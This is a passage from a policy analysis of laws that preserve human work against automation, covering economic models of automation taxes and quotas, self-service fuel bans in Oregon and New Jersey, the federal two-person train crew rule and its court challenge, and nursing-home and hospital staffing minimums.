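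The model can't settle this question because it has a single household that earns all the wages and owns all the machines. Nobody in that economy loses when wages collapse, and the household is poorer when the government slows automation. The case for slowing it depends on people who live on wages alone, whom the model leaves out. The model also has only one kind of worker, so anyone displaced from one job can immediately do any other.

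Some work might stay human without a government plan. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs," a term from a 2023 paper by Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs for work that society may prefer to leave to people even when machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough such jobs would keep labour scarce and wages growing. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that all of them would last. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify sending defendants to human judges, and a good enough robot priest might pass for a person.

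Korinek and Juelfs also ask whether work is worth preserving for its own sake. They conclude that if machines drive wages down far enough, society should let people stop working and support them in other ways, beginning with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. People who like the structure and purpose of a job could keep working for low pay without a law requiring anyone to hire them. Governments would have a reason to encourage work only if it also benefits others, for instance through social ties or political stability, or if people underrate what work does for them. Even then, Korinek and Juelfs suspect there are better ways to provide those benefits. A human-share floor is hard to defend on this view because it keeps people in jobs whether they love the work or would rather have the money without working.

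### A simulation in which dearer AI costs more jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah 2026) simulates a labour market in which unemployment rises more when AI is more expensive, whereas all the arguments for a tax assume that making AI more expensive protects workers. The simulation has 300 human job seekers and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. AI systems enter the market as workers and apply for the same jobs as people. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when an AI worker costs 70 percent of a human wage, by 7.0 points at 80 percent, and by 9.2 points when the AI costs as much as a person.

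Cheap AI makes firms grow. When AI costs 70 percent of the wage, firms end up with 312 positions in total, and some of the new ones go to people. At equal cost, firms have 277 positions and no longer dismiss anyone for AI, but AI still fills openings as people leave, because it applies to five firms at a time while a person finds about one opening. Limiting AI to one application at a time barely changes the result, since it still doesn't tire or hold out for better pay.

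This does not show that a tax on AI must reduce employment, because the parameters are invented, wages never adjust, and Fofanah did not test AI that costs more than a person. Firms in the simulation hire the cheapest suitable applicant and choose the human in a tie, so a tax that pushed AI above the human wage could reverse the pattern. Still, firms that use cheap technology often expand, and a tax could do harm if it stopped that expansion but was too low to make people competitive. This depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In the simulation, AI at 70 percent of the human wage raises unemployment by less than one point if customers buy much more, and by 7.2 points if they buy only a little more.

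Dismissals account for only part of the job losses. When Fofanah's simulation made firing so expensive that firms stopped doing it, people still lost 5.0 jobs to AI priced at 70 percent of the wage, compared with 12.2 without the restriction. A human-share floor would protect some of those 5.0 jobs because it also covers new openings. But it would raise firms' costs and keep firms small, and the simulation does not include a floor, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

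### From a tax to a quota or a ban

The best tax rates in these models are mostly far lower than the hidden tax in a human-share floor. In the bookkeeping town, the 30 percent floor worked like a $9 tax on software that cost $10, or 90 percent. For each model's best rate, the table below shows the floor that would produce the same hidden tax in that town. The comparison is rough because the tax in Beraja and Zorzi's model is on investment, while the tax in Costinot and Werning's is on the machines themselves.

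| Model | Best tax on automation | Floor with the same hidden tax |
|---|---|---|
| Costinot and Werning | 1 to 3.7% | 0.3 to 1.2% |
| Beraja and Zorzi | up to 7% | 2.3% |
| *The AI Layoff Trap*, ten-firm example | 105% | 35% |

Only the last could justify a floor of 30 percent, and only if workers across the economy face it together. A ban in one industry goes far beyond any of them.

A 7 percent tax would not save any bookkeepers' jobs if software costs $10 and a person costs $40 for the same work, because it would raise the price of the software only to $10.70. Small taxes delay the adoption of machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers. They have little effect in the cases that worry legislators most, in which AI costs a fraction of a wage. Anyone who wants to keep people in those jobs has to go well beyond what the models recommend or give a reason that the models leave out.

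Costinot and Werning's tax may shrink as machines get better, but the hidden tax in a fixed floor grows as software gets cheaper. If the software's price halves to $5, the 30 percent floor amounts to a tax of 210 percent.

One advantage of a quota is that it controls the pace of automation directly. Beraja and Zorzi's result is about how fast automation should go, and the tax is one way to reach that pace. A legislature cannot easily tell what tax would produce a given pace, especially when AI prices are falling quickly, but it could write the pace into law as a minimum share of work for people that falls every year. Suppose an industry would eventually automate all its work, at a rate that gets it halfway in 16 years. After ten years, people would still do 65 percent of the work. To delay the halfway point to 22 years, the law would have to set the minimum for year ten at 73 percent. After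 25 years, people would do 34 percent of the work without the rule and 45 percent with it. These differences are modest, and the legislature would still have to guess what firms would have done without the rule.

No American bill discussed so far works like this. The therapy and teaching laws have no end date. Colorado's 2026 truck bill would have required a driver in every heavy truck until 2031, then dropped the requirement entirely. A rule that ends all at once delays the shock more than it spreads it out. Colorado's bill would have helped if drivers spent the five years moving to other work, but much less if they expected the legislature to renew it.

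In the most extreme scenario, permanently reserving a fixed share of tasks for people would also eventually stop growth. If a law reserved 10 percent of all tasks forever, Korinek and Suh's equations and parameter values imply that wages would rise to about ten times their starting level and output to about twelve times, and then stay there, because people can do only so much of the reserved work and everything else depends on it. Workers would still be much better off than if wages collapsed and they had no other income. But if a government kept releasing tasks to machines at 9 percent a year, both wages and output would eventually be higher than under the fixed share, so even a government that cares only about wages should prefer a shrinking share.

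Unlike a floor, a tax also raises money. The floor's hidden subsidy can go to a 22-year-old who joined last month, while people who have already lost their jobs get nothing. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the people who need help are experienced workers in the first years after their occupation declines, and young people should choose a different occupation.

A House bill of August 2026 would tax AI firms to fund public jobs. If it taxes their profits, then by the reasoning in *The AI Layoff Trap* it would raise money without changing many employers' decisions to automate. If it taxes the use of AI, it would also slow automation. The jobs would replace part of the income that displaced workers lose. Their value depends on whether the work produces something the public wants, such as care for elderly neighbours or school repairs, since useless paperwork would cost taxpayers as much.

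## A natural experiment: bans on self-service fuel

The costs in the last two sections came from models. The best place to find a measured cost is the gas station, because two American states long required stations to have attendants pump fuel. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 and Oregon in 1951. Oregon later relaxed its ban in some counties before others, which let economists compare prices in the two groups. Where self-service is allowed, customers replace the attendants with the help of automatic shut-off nozzles and card readers, so the case is closer to a supermarket's self-checkout than to a chatbot.

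### How the bans began

In the late 1940s, Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and charged less than his competitors. Rival owners tried to intimidate him, including with a drive-by shooting at the station. When that failed, they formed an alliance and proposed a ban on self-service, according to The Conversation. Nearly half the states had such a ban in the late 1960s. Most repealed it over the next decade, leaving New Jersey and Oregon as the last two.

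The legislatures gave safety as their main reason. New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Section 34:3A-4* (2023), which dates from 1989, lists fire, crime, falls and toxic fumes, and does not mention jobs. Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 480.315 Policy* repeats most of that list and adds wet weather. The fourteenth of its seventeen findings is that self-service contributes to unemployment, "particularly among young people".

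Neither list includes any accident figures. Oregon also weakened its own fire argument by letting motorcyclists fill their own tanks and by allowing self-service first in remote counties at night, when help is likely to be furthest away. According to the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 480*, an oil company challenged the ban, and in 1989 a state appeals court upheld it because the legislature had a rational basis for it. The court did not ask for better evidence, since a law can pass that test without preventing any fires.

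New Jersey's legislature also found "no conclusive evidence" that self-service keeps fuel prices down, and Oregon's said that it does not. Oregon's later changes to its ban made it possible to check whether self-service lowers prices.

### What happened to prices

Since January 2018, Oregon has let stations in counties with fewer than 40,000 people offer self-service. *Self-service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) compares prices in those counties with prices in the rest of the state, before and after the change, using a method called difference-in-differences. If prices had fallen by 10 cents a gallon in the rural counties and by 5.6 cents elsewhere, the estimated effect of the new rule would be a drop of 4.4 cents. Changes in crude oil prices or state taxes mostly cancel out because they affect both groups. The method assumes that prices in the two groups would have moved together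 if the law had stayed the same.

Melo used daily prices at individual stations from 2016 to 2019, as reported to GasBuddy, an app that drivers use to find cheap fuel. The rule change lowered prices by 4.4 cents a gallon. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Melo calculates that the average American driver, who uses 656 gallons a year, would save about $29 annually, and a household with three drivers roughly $90.

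A full ban probably costs more than 4.4 cents. The rural counties did not start from a full ban, since Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 480.341* (2015) already let their stations offer self-service between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. Three coastal counties then had their own night-only rule under *ORS 480.343*, which is no longer in force. Stations just outside the rural counties may also have cut their prices to keep customers, which would have lowered prices in the comparison group and shrunk the measured gap.

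Melo adds that ending the ban should save more in Oregon's cities and in New Jersey than in rural Oregon, where wages are lower. But a city attendant also fills more cars per hour, while a rural one may spend much of the shift waiting, so the labour cost per gallon could be higher in either place.

Earlier estimates are close to Melo's. In 2000, economists who compared the two states with the rest of the country found that the bans raised stations' margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon (roughly 4 to 7 cents in 2018 money). In 2012, the Oregon Office of Economic Analysis also estimated 3 to 5 cents, based on what Oregon's stations would look like if they matched Washington's, and called this an upper bound.

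Some people think the ban had little or no effect on prices. A spokeswoman for the motorists' association AAA said research showed it was not a significant factor in Oregon, according to East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023). Scott (2007), in *Fill'er Up*, argued that the bans in both states made good sense and could bring benefits without raising prices, partly because stations with attendants have fewer accidents and pay lower insurance premiums. But Melo measured the price at the pump, which already reflects any change in premiums that stations passed on, and that price still fell.

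AAA's observation is easier to reconcile with Melo's result. An effect of 4.4 cents is hard to see in state averages because other differences between states are larger. In 2012, gasoline tax was 31 cents a gallon in Oregon, 37.5 in Washington and 47.7 in California. Oregon drivers could therefore pay less for fuel than drivers in neighbouring states and still pay more than they would without the ban.

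### The partial repeal of 2023

Oregon extended self-service to the whole state in August 2023, when Governor Tina Kotek let a bill become law by not vetoing it, as CSP Daily News (2023) reported. The law replaced the ban with a minimum staffing rule, although people often call it the end of the ban. Under Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 480.332 Fuel dispensing devices*, a station may not have more self-service pumps than attended ones and must designate at least one person to serve customers. Except in low-population counties in the east, it may open the self-service pumps only while an attendant is available. It must charge the same price at both kinds of pump, a provision AAA supported so that elderly and disabled drivers would not pay extra.

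A station that employed one attendant per shift before the change must still employ one, so it saves nothing. Larger stations may save a little, and the equal-price rule spreads any saving over all their customers. Consistent with this, the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* found no clear change in Oregon's prices, though it notes that other price movements could have hidden one.

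### What the bans did to stations and jobs

The bans also changed what kind of station got built. Vandegrift and Bisti (2001), in *The Economic Effects of New Jersey's Self-Serve Operations Ban on Retail Gasoline Markets*, studied a random sample of stations in one New Jersey county. The ban reduced the number of pumps, because a station that must staff its pumps gains less from adding more. It also favoured repair shops over convenience stores, which need less labour and more equipment. The ban may therefore have preserved some mechanics' jobs and prevented some jobs in convenience stores. The 2000 comparison found that the bans did hardly anything for small stations, whose owners had asked for protection.

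Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, estimated that self-service stations need about a quarter fewer attendants than full-service ones. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need three attendants instead of four. The estimate uses census records of individual American stations from 1977 to 1992, which cover each station's employment and the gallons it sold at full-service and self-service pumps.

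Their other estimates of the reduction range from a sixth to a half. The true figure today is probably above a quarter, because most of the stations they studied had no card readers at the pump and still needed someone to take payment.

### The cost per job in Oregon

Most of the figures for a rough estimate of the cost per job kept come from these studies. Oregonians buy about 1.5 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so at 4.4 cents a gallon, a statewide ban costs them $66 million a year. The state economist calculated in 2012 that Oregon's stations had 9,810 employees and would have had 2,407 fewer if they had employed as many people per resident as Washington's did. That works out to about $27,400 a year per job.

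Basker and colleagues' ratio of one attendant for every 700,000 gallons gives about 2,140 jobs in Oregon, at a cost of $30,800 each. That is close to the 2,407 jobs from the comparison with Washington, which is reassuring because the two methods share no data on jobs. The table shows how much the estimate changes when one input changes.

| Assumption | Cost per job kept |
|---|---|
| 4.4 cents a gallon, 2,407 jobs | $27,400 |
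| 3 cents a gallon | $18,700 |
| 6 cents a gallon | $37,400 |
| One job per 700,000 gallons | $30,800 |
| Self-service replaces only a sixth of attendants | $46,200 |
| Self-service replaces half of attendants | $15,400 |

The number of jobs is the weakest input, because it is based on attributing the whole difference in staffing between Oregon and Washington to the ban, though the states also differ in taxes and in how many stations they have. A much higher figure of 8,000 jobs has circulated for Oregon and would lower the cost to about $8,000 per job. That figure cannot be right if the state's count of employees is correct, because it would leave 1,810 people to run 915 stations. The price effect is also uncertain, since it comes from small counties that contain a minority of the state's drivers. The volume of gasoline matters least, because a plausible error in it would change the result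 by only about $2,000.

Attendants earn close to the minimum wage, which was $10.75 an hour in most of Oregon from July 2018. At 34 hours a week, the average that Basker and colleagues use, that comes to $19,000 a year. On the central estimate, drivers paid about $1.44 for every dollar of an attendant's pay. Part of the extra 44 cents would have gone to payroll taxes.

How much attendants gained depends on what other work they could find. Oregon's unemployment rate was about 4 percent in 2018, and an attendant who could have moved to a shop job at the same wage gained almost nothing. One who would have stayed unemployed gained about $7,600, using Mas and Pallais's estimate that free time is worth 60 percent of pay, so drivers lost $3.60 for each $1 that attendant gained. New Jersey stations struggled to find attendants during the pandemic, which suggests that many attendants had other choices.

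Unlike customers in the bookkeeping example, drivers get a service for the extra money, since they can stay in the car while someone else fills the tank. The ban costs them 4.4 cents per gallon, or 53 cents on a 12-gallon purchase. In a survey of New Jersey adults by the Monmouth University Poll (2022), 26 percent said they would choose an attendant even if it cost 15 cents more per gallon. If that is true and they buy 26 percent of the fuel, the service is worth at least 3.9 cents on the average gallon, which covers most of the ban's cost even before counting its value to other drivers.

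That reading has a serious problem. Where self-service is legal, stations can still offer attendants at a higher price, yet Basker and colleagues found that full service had virtually disappeared by 1992. Either fewer drivers will pay for an attendant than say they would, or stations cannot afford to keep one for a quarter of their customers. In the second case, a ban gives those drivers a service the market would not provide, but it makes everyone else pay for it too.

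### Why New Jersey keeps its ban

New Jersey is now the only state that forbids self-service statewide. The FDU Poll's *NJ Voters Still Prefer Full Service at the Pumps* (2026) found that 64 percent of the state's voters support the rule and 24 percent oppose it, nearly the same as in 2012. The pollsters advise some caution because the question was filler in an experiment about something else and was sent to voters only by text message.

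The Rutgers-Eagleton Poll's *Something New Jerseyans Can Agree On* (2022) found that 73 percent of New Jerseyans preferred to have someone else pump their gas, including 87 percent of women and 55 percent of men. Support was highest among households with incomes under $50,000, at 83 percent. These households have the most reason to care about $29 a year, so the objection that the ban burdens the poor would probably surprise many of them.

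Some voters who want attendants kept would still allow self-service. In the Monmouth survey, 54 percent favoured allowing it if every station had to keep an attendant, but 60 percent opposed it if stations could drop full service. Offered a saving of 15 cents a gallon, 70 percent said they would pump their own. Only 21 percent believed that self-service would make gas cheaper, and 76 percent expected the price to stay about the same. Most voters therefore think they would give up a service without saving money. If Melo is right, the price would fall slightly, by 4 cents a gallon, but nobody has asked voters whether they would pump their own gas for that saving.

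Station owners have overstated the saving from self-service. Their association, NJGCA, once defended the ban but changed sides when attendants became hard to find. Its director, Sal Risalvato, predicted a saving of 15 cents or more a gallon. He also used the Monmouth result to argue for choice in NJGCA's *New Poll Proves New Jersey Wants Choice at the Pump*. CBS News reported that more than 75 stations cut the price of regular gas by 20 cents a gallon for a day in a 2022 demonstration.

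Attendants' wages cannot account for a saving of that size. New Jersey has about 7,000 attendants earning around $16 an hour, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center. (The Conversation reports 7,410, based on 3,205 stations with two attendants each, but that makes 6,410.) If all 7,000 worked full time, they would earn $233 million a year, or about 6 cents for each of the roughly 3.7 billion gallons bought in the state. A saving of 15 cents a gallon would equal $79,000 per attendant, more than twice a full-time attendant's pay.

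Governor Jon Corzine's office had also estimated 6 cents, and Corzine dropped the idea in 2006, according to WHYY's *Christie*. The attempt lasted a week. "This is not a fight that we want to take to the death," Corzine said, as quoted by Patton in *It's New Jersey. Don't Get Out of the Car*. Chris Christie proposed self-service while running for governor in 2009 but later dropped it too. He later cited a private poll in which 78 percent of women were opposed, and recalled a warning from an earlier governor, Tom Kean, who had tried it and "got crucified" (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ will never have self-serve gas because lawmakers fear women voters*). Phil Murphy called it "political suicide". Both main candidates in the 2025 election opposed any change, according to The New York Sun's *Sherrill and Ciattarelli Slam the Brakes on Changing New Jersey’s Beloved Ban* (2025).

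Their caution makes political sense. If a governor ended the ban, each driver would save about 55 cents a week, which few would notice. But drivers who dislike the cold or the smell would notice the missing attendant on their next visit, and attendants would lose their jobs immediately. Reform bills have therefore tried to keep attendants. The 2022 bill would have required stations with more than four pumps to offer full service from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. while letting them charge less for self-service (Michigan Public, 2022). State Senator Jon Bramnick reintroduced a similar bill in 2025. Such a bill could win over the 54 percent, but the more attendants it keeps, the less it can lower prices.

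## Official cost accounts of minimum staffing: trains, nursing homes and hospitals

Economists could measure the cost of Oregon's self-service ban because the state relaxed it in some counties first, but a government that proposes a minimum staffing rule usually has to estimate the cost in advance. American agencies do this by comparing what they expect to happen under the rule with a *baseline*, which is their guess at what employers would do without it. In the spring of 2024, one federal agency put the cost of a minimum crew for freight trains at $6.6 million over ten years, and another put the cost of minimum staffing in nursing homes at $43 billion. The gap is partly because nursing homes employ far more people than railroads do, and partly because the railroad agency's estimate did not include any crew wages.

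### Full-crew laws and featherbedding

Some of the first American minimum staffing rules covered train crews. An Arkansas law of 1907 required six people on most long freight trains: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Many other states passed similar "full-crew" laws. Brakemen had once run along the roofs of the cars to turn the brakes by hand, but by 1907 air brakes, which the engineer controls, had replaced most of that work. Unions defended the laws by saying that brakemen still threw switches and walked back with flags to warn following trains.

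The railroads challenged the Arkansas laws in the Supreme Court several times between 1911 and 1968 and lost every time. In the 1968 case they showed that trains had to take on extra men at the state line, just as a driverless truck would have to pick up a driver there under some of the bills described earlier. The court held that the evidence on safety was mixed and that weighing it was the legislature's job.

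Critics called such rules *featherbedding*, meaning pay for work that nobody needs. The best-known case was the fireman on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend. A 1937 agreement kept firemen on most of them as lookouts and relief engineers. In 1959 the railroads claimed that featherbedding of all kinds cost them $500 million a year, but they counted all the disputed work as worthless.

Congress tried to ban featherbedding in 1947 by forbidding unions to make employers pay for work that nobody performs, but the ban covered very little. Newspaper printers at the time were setting "bogus" type, which duplicated advertisements that had arrived ready to print, and then melting it down. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that unions could lawfully demand pay for this because the printers did do the work. The ruling would also protect a clerk who spends all day approving an insurer's automated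 decisions.

In 1963 Congress sent the dispute over firemen to binding arbitration, and the board let railroads eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Long-serving firemen could stay until they left or retired, while many recent hires got severance pay. This protected existing workers without preserving the jobs for the next generation, which is close to the best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's model.

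In the following decades railroads negotiated away most brakemen's jobs too, often by buying the workers out. The average crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two were the engineer, who drives, and the conductor, who looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. By 2015, according to Fortune (2015), the railroads were pushing to go below two, citing automated safety systems. Union contracts prevented this.

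### The two-person rule and its exemptions

In July 2013 a parked train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Its one-man crew had set too few hand brakes before leaving it for the night. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person crew minimum in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 under the first Trump administration, and issued a new version under President Biden in April 2024.

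The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires two people on every train by default, with exceptions that depend on the railroad's size and cargo. Regional and short-line railroads that had run one-person trains for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo. They must notify the agency, adopt rules for emergencies and fit the locomotive with an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. Small railroads may also start new one-person service on the same terms if they don't carry the more dangerous materials.

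The largest railroads, known as Class I, need special approval to run trains with one person. So do small railroads that want to start carrying dangerous cargo with one person. The applicant must describe the operation under 15 headings and submit a risk assessment. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the FRA approves the request if it finds that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. An approved railroad must report on safety every year.

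This test is better designed than anything in the state laws on therapy and driving, because it gives a railroad with good enough technology a legal way out of the requirement. An Illinois chatbot company has no such option. Proving the case is difficult, though, because the railroad must show that it equals a standard nobody has measured. The FRA has no accident data that compare the two kinds of crew.

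### Forty times apart

The agency's ten-year estimate, in 2022 dollars and with later years discounted at 7 percent, consists of these items:

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Alerters for one-person trains | $4.43 million |
| Notices and operating rules | $0.70 million |
| Risk assessments and special approvals | $0.82 million |
| Annual reports | $0.18 million |
| Government administration | $0.51 million |
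| Pay of second crew members | $0 |
| Total | $6.64 million |

Two-thirds of the cost of the two-person rule is therefore for equipment on one-person trains. The FRA reasoned that railroads already running two-person trains would not have to change anything, and that those wanting to drop to one person could apply to do so and avoid any extra wages. It also argued that applying would cause no delay, because planning the change would take a railroad about as long anyway.

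The Association of American Railroads, which represents the large companies, says one-person crews would save them $264.7 million over the first ten years of a gradual changeover. The figure comes from a 2016 analysis by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reported in FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule*. The association calls the special approval process "illusory". Its figure is 40 times the agency's, though the two are not strictly comparable because the analysis predates the final rule by eight years.

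Even the industry's estimate is small, averaging $26.5 million a year. If a conductor costs $120,000 a year in pay and benefits, that would cover about 220 conductors, in an industry that employs tens of thousands. Either railroads would have switched to one-person crews very gradually, or they would have spent much of the saving on staff who drive out to trains that break down. The association has said that railroads would probably station such staff in some remote areas and keep two people on some trains with hazardous cargo.

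The rule's wage cost depends on what railroads would have done without it, and the evidence is mixed. According to Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule*, labour agreements prevent every Class I railroad from running one-person trains. While those agreements last, the rule costs the big companies almost nothing. But the agreements come up for renewal, and the unions representing engineers and conductors believed that the companies meant to change them. In their joint comment on the proposal, BLET and SMART-TD (2022) warned that executives hoped to begin cutting crews in 2023, which would mean the FRA's baseline was wrong if the unions were right.

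Opponents had the reverse problem. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Safety Regulations Should Guard Against Unintentional Harm* complained that the agency wanted to make railroads do "what they are already doing". If so, the rule serves no purpose but also adds almost no cost.

The number of small railroads affected was also disputed. The FRA first counted seven that ran one-person trains. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office objected that this was far too low, and the FRA raised its figure to 73. The short lines' association counts 420 with one crew member in the locomotive, according to the Association of American Railroads. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between 73 and 420, because under the rule a conductor who rides elsewhere on the train still counts as the second person.

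The agency also used its low total to answer railroads' warning that higher costs would push freight onto trucks, which crash more often than trains. It replied in its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* that the rule would cost less than these critics projected, which is true if wages are left out. If trucks become driverless while trains keep their conductors, some freight will probably move to the road.

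### Whether the second person makes trains safer

The FRA did not estimate the benefits in dollars because it lacked the data. It relied instead on four kinds of evidence, all of which the court accepted.

It first pointed out that some freight trains are now nearly three miles long, and that accidents caused by human error rose from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. Almost every train had two people aboard in those years, so the increase is not evidence that one person is more dangerous. It may mean that running trains has become harder, which is a reason for caution about any change.

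The FRA also cited six research reports on how engineers and conductors work together and catch each other's mistakes, though in 2019 it had concluded that the same reports did not show one-person trains to be less safe. Its third reason was that Positive Train Control, a system that automatically stops trains to prevent collisions and speeding, was still new and sometimes failed. The agency listed eight of a conductor's safety functions that the system does not perform. This task-by-task comparison is the most useful part of its case, because a railroad could respond by automating the missing tasks.

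The rest of the evidence came from about 13,500 public comments, more than 98.5 percent of which supported the rule. One former engineer described a small child on the track who ignored the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away. Others described conductors who uncoupled cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. These stories show that a second crew member sometimes saves a life, but not how often, or whether the second person also distracts the engineer. Most people killed on the railways are at crossings or trespassing on the track, where a crew can seldom do much.

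The Lac-Mégantic disaster is weaker evidence for requiring two-person crews than it appears. Canadian investigators could not establish that a second crew member would have prevented it, and in 2019 the FRA attributed it to a failure to follow the rules. But setting hand brakes along a parked train is slow, tiring work, and two people are more likely to finish it.

Better data will take a long time to collect. If one-person trains had 25 percent more human-error accidents than the 2022 average, researchers would need about 100 million miles of one-person running to detect the difference with the usual statistical confidence. The 73 small railroads would take almost 14 years to run that far if they averaged 100,000 such miles a year each. The FRA has so far been unable to identify accidents on one-person trains in its records, but the new rule requires railroads that already run these trains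 to submit up to five years of their own data.

The agency could still have calculated how much safety the rule would have to deliver to justify its cost. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at about $13 million. At the railroads' figure of $26.5 million a year, the rule would break even if it saved two lives a year, or prevented one disaster on the scale of Lac-Mégantic every 23 years. It could conceivably do that, though its yearly cost would grow if one-person crews would otherwise have become normal. This calculation needs an honest figure for wages, which the agency did not supply.

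### The Eleventh Circuit's ruling

Six railroads and two trade associations asked the courts to strike down the rule. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. Judge Robin Rosenbaum wrote the opinion, which Judge Embry Kidd joined, and Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented.

On safety, the majority held that the law does not require an agency to have statistics before it acts. Major rail accidents are rare and can be catastrophic, so waiting for enough of them to produce those statistics would defeat the purpose of preventing them. The judges asked only whether the FRA had given a reasonable explanation. Like the Supreme Court in 1968, they did not find that bigger crews are safer.

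The third issue in the opinion was the missing wages. The railroads said that lost savings were the largest cost of the rule and that the agency had ignored them. The majority gave several answers:

- The railroad safety statute does not oblige the FRA to weigh costs in the way the Clean Air Act obliged the environmental agency to in an earlier Supreme Court case.
- The railroads' own estimates were for the 2016 proposal, which would have permanently banned one-person crews on some hazardous trains.
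- The agency's estimate had dropped from as much as $27.7 million in 2016 to $6.6 million, but wages explained little of the drop. After exemptions, the 2016 analysis had included only $2.01 million for second crew members.
- The railroads had not shown that the FRA would refuse their applications.

Branch agreed that the agency did not have to do a cost-benefit analysis, but wrote that once it did one, it could not leave out an entire category of obvious costs. She called it an "absurdity" to require more labour and refuse to acknowledge its cost. The agency's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that it expected two people to remain the general rule. Even a railroad that won approval would have to keep paying two people while it waited. The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that had filed a brief against the rule, had made the same point about wages, as it notes in *Eleventh Circuit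 Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*.

Branch also objected that the FRA had reversed its 2019 findings using largely the same reports. The majority replied that another appeals court had struck down the 2019 decision, so there was no existing policy to reverse, and that the agency had explained the change anyway.

The majority's view may be legally sound, since courts give agencies a lot of room, but the dissent has the stronger economic argument. The more applications the FRA refuses, the more conductors the rule keeps employed and the more it costs in wages. The rule cannot protect many jobs for $6.6 million, which would pay for about eight conductors a year at $120,000 each.

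Government lawyers defended the rule in court, which is unusual for a deregulating administration. The railroads had asked for repeal in May 2025, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had told senators at his confirmation hearing that he supported two-person crews, according to Progressive Railroading. The engineers' union, BLET, now wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor by statute. That would remove the "as safe or safer" exception and protect two specific crafts, while the present rule sets only the number of crew members.

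### Nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which pays for most American nursing-home care, issued a staffing rule for nursing homes in May 2024. The rule would have required each home to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides, and to keep a registered nurse on site around the clock. The requirements would have taken effect over several years, with more time for rural homes and exemptions where workers were scarce.

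The agency expected about four in five homes to have to add staff, at a cost of $43 billion over ten years. Homes would have needed roughly 90,000 more nurses and aides, in an industry that had lost a large part of its workforce in the pandemic. The industry's association estimated that the 2023 proposal would require 102,000 more workers and cost $6.8 billion a year. That is about $66,700 per additional job, a plausible cost for an aide or nurse with benefits. The two estimates were much closer than those of the railroads and the FRA because both started from payroll records that every home has to file.

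The federal estimate counted the cost of hiring but could not show where the workers would come from. A home with 100 residents and 320 hours of care a day could comply by hiring about five more full-time workers, or by admitting no one until it was down to 91 residents. A shortage of aides makes homes more likely to cut admissions, which leaves families with fewer beds to choose from. The rule came with hardly any new money, although Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, covers more than 60 percent of residents and homes cannot raise its rates themselves.

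Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. At a cost of $4.3 billion a year, that would be around $330,000 per life saved, which is low by the standards of safety regulation, even though many residents have only a year or two left to live. The estimate relies on the observed link between staffing and deaths, but better-staffed homes may have fewer deaths for other reasons.

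Studies of earlier state minimums are less encouraging. Jordan Matsudaira examined a California law that raised required staffing hours starting in 2000, comparing homes that had to hire with homes that already complied. Staffing rose in the homes that had to hire, mostly through aides, but Matsudaira found no clear improvement in residents' health. Min Chen and David Grabowski studied increases in the California and Ohio minimums and found about 5 percent more nursing hours and fewer serious violations, but also a shift towards less qualified staff and cuts among workers the rule did not count, such as cleaners. Employers met the minimum with the cheapest hours that qualified, which CMS had tried to prevent with its separate minimum for registered nurses.

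The nursing home rule never took full effect. In April 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down its main parts because Congress had already required a registered nurse for eight hours a day, and CMS could not raise that to 24. A judge in Iowa reached a similar conclusion in June. The budget law of July 2025 then barred enforcement until the autumn of 2034, which the Congressional Budget Office estimated would save the government about $23 billion, and CMS repealed the requirements that December. The wording of the statutes mattered most in court, since the railroad agency had a general power to regulate safety, while Congress had set a specific number of hours for nursing homes. In Congress, the nursing home rule's large official cost meant that blocking it counted as a large saving, whereas repealing the train rule would save the federal budget next to nothing on paper.

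### Nurse ratios in California's hospitals

California was the first state to set nurse-to-patient ratios for whole hospitals. Under a 1999 law, hospitals had to have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care from 2004, and one for every five on general medical and surgical wards from 2005. Researchers could compare Californian hospitals with those in other states, which had no such law. They could also compare hospitals within California, since some already met the ratios and others did not.

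The ratios increased staffing. A survey of more than 22,000 nurses, published by Linda Aiken and colleagues in 2010, found that Californian nurses on medical and surgical wards cared for about two fewer patients each than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Later work found no decline in the skill level of nursing staff, although many people had expected hospitals to meet the ratios with less-trained licensed vocational nurses. The regulations limited how many of these nurses could count toward the ratios.

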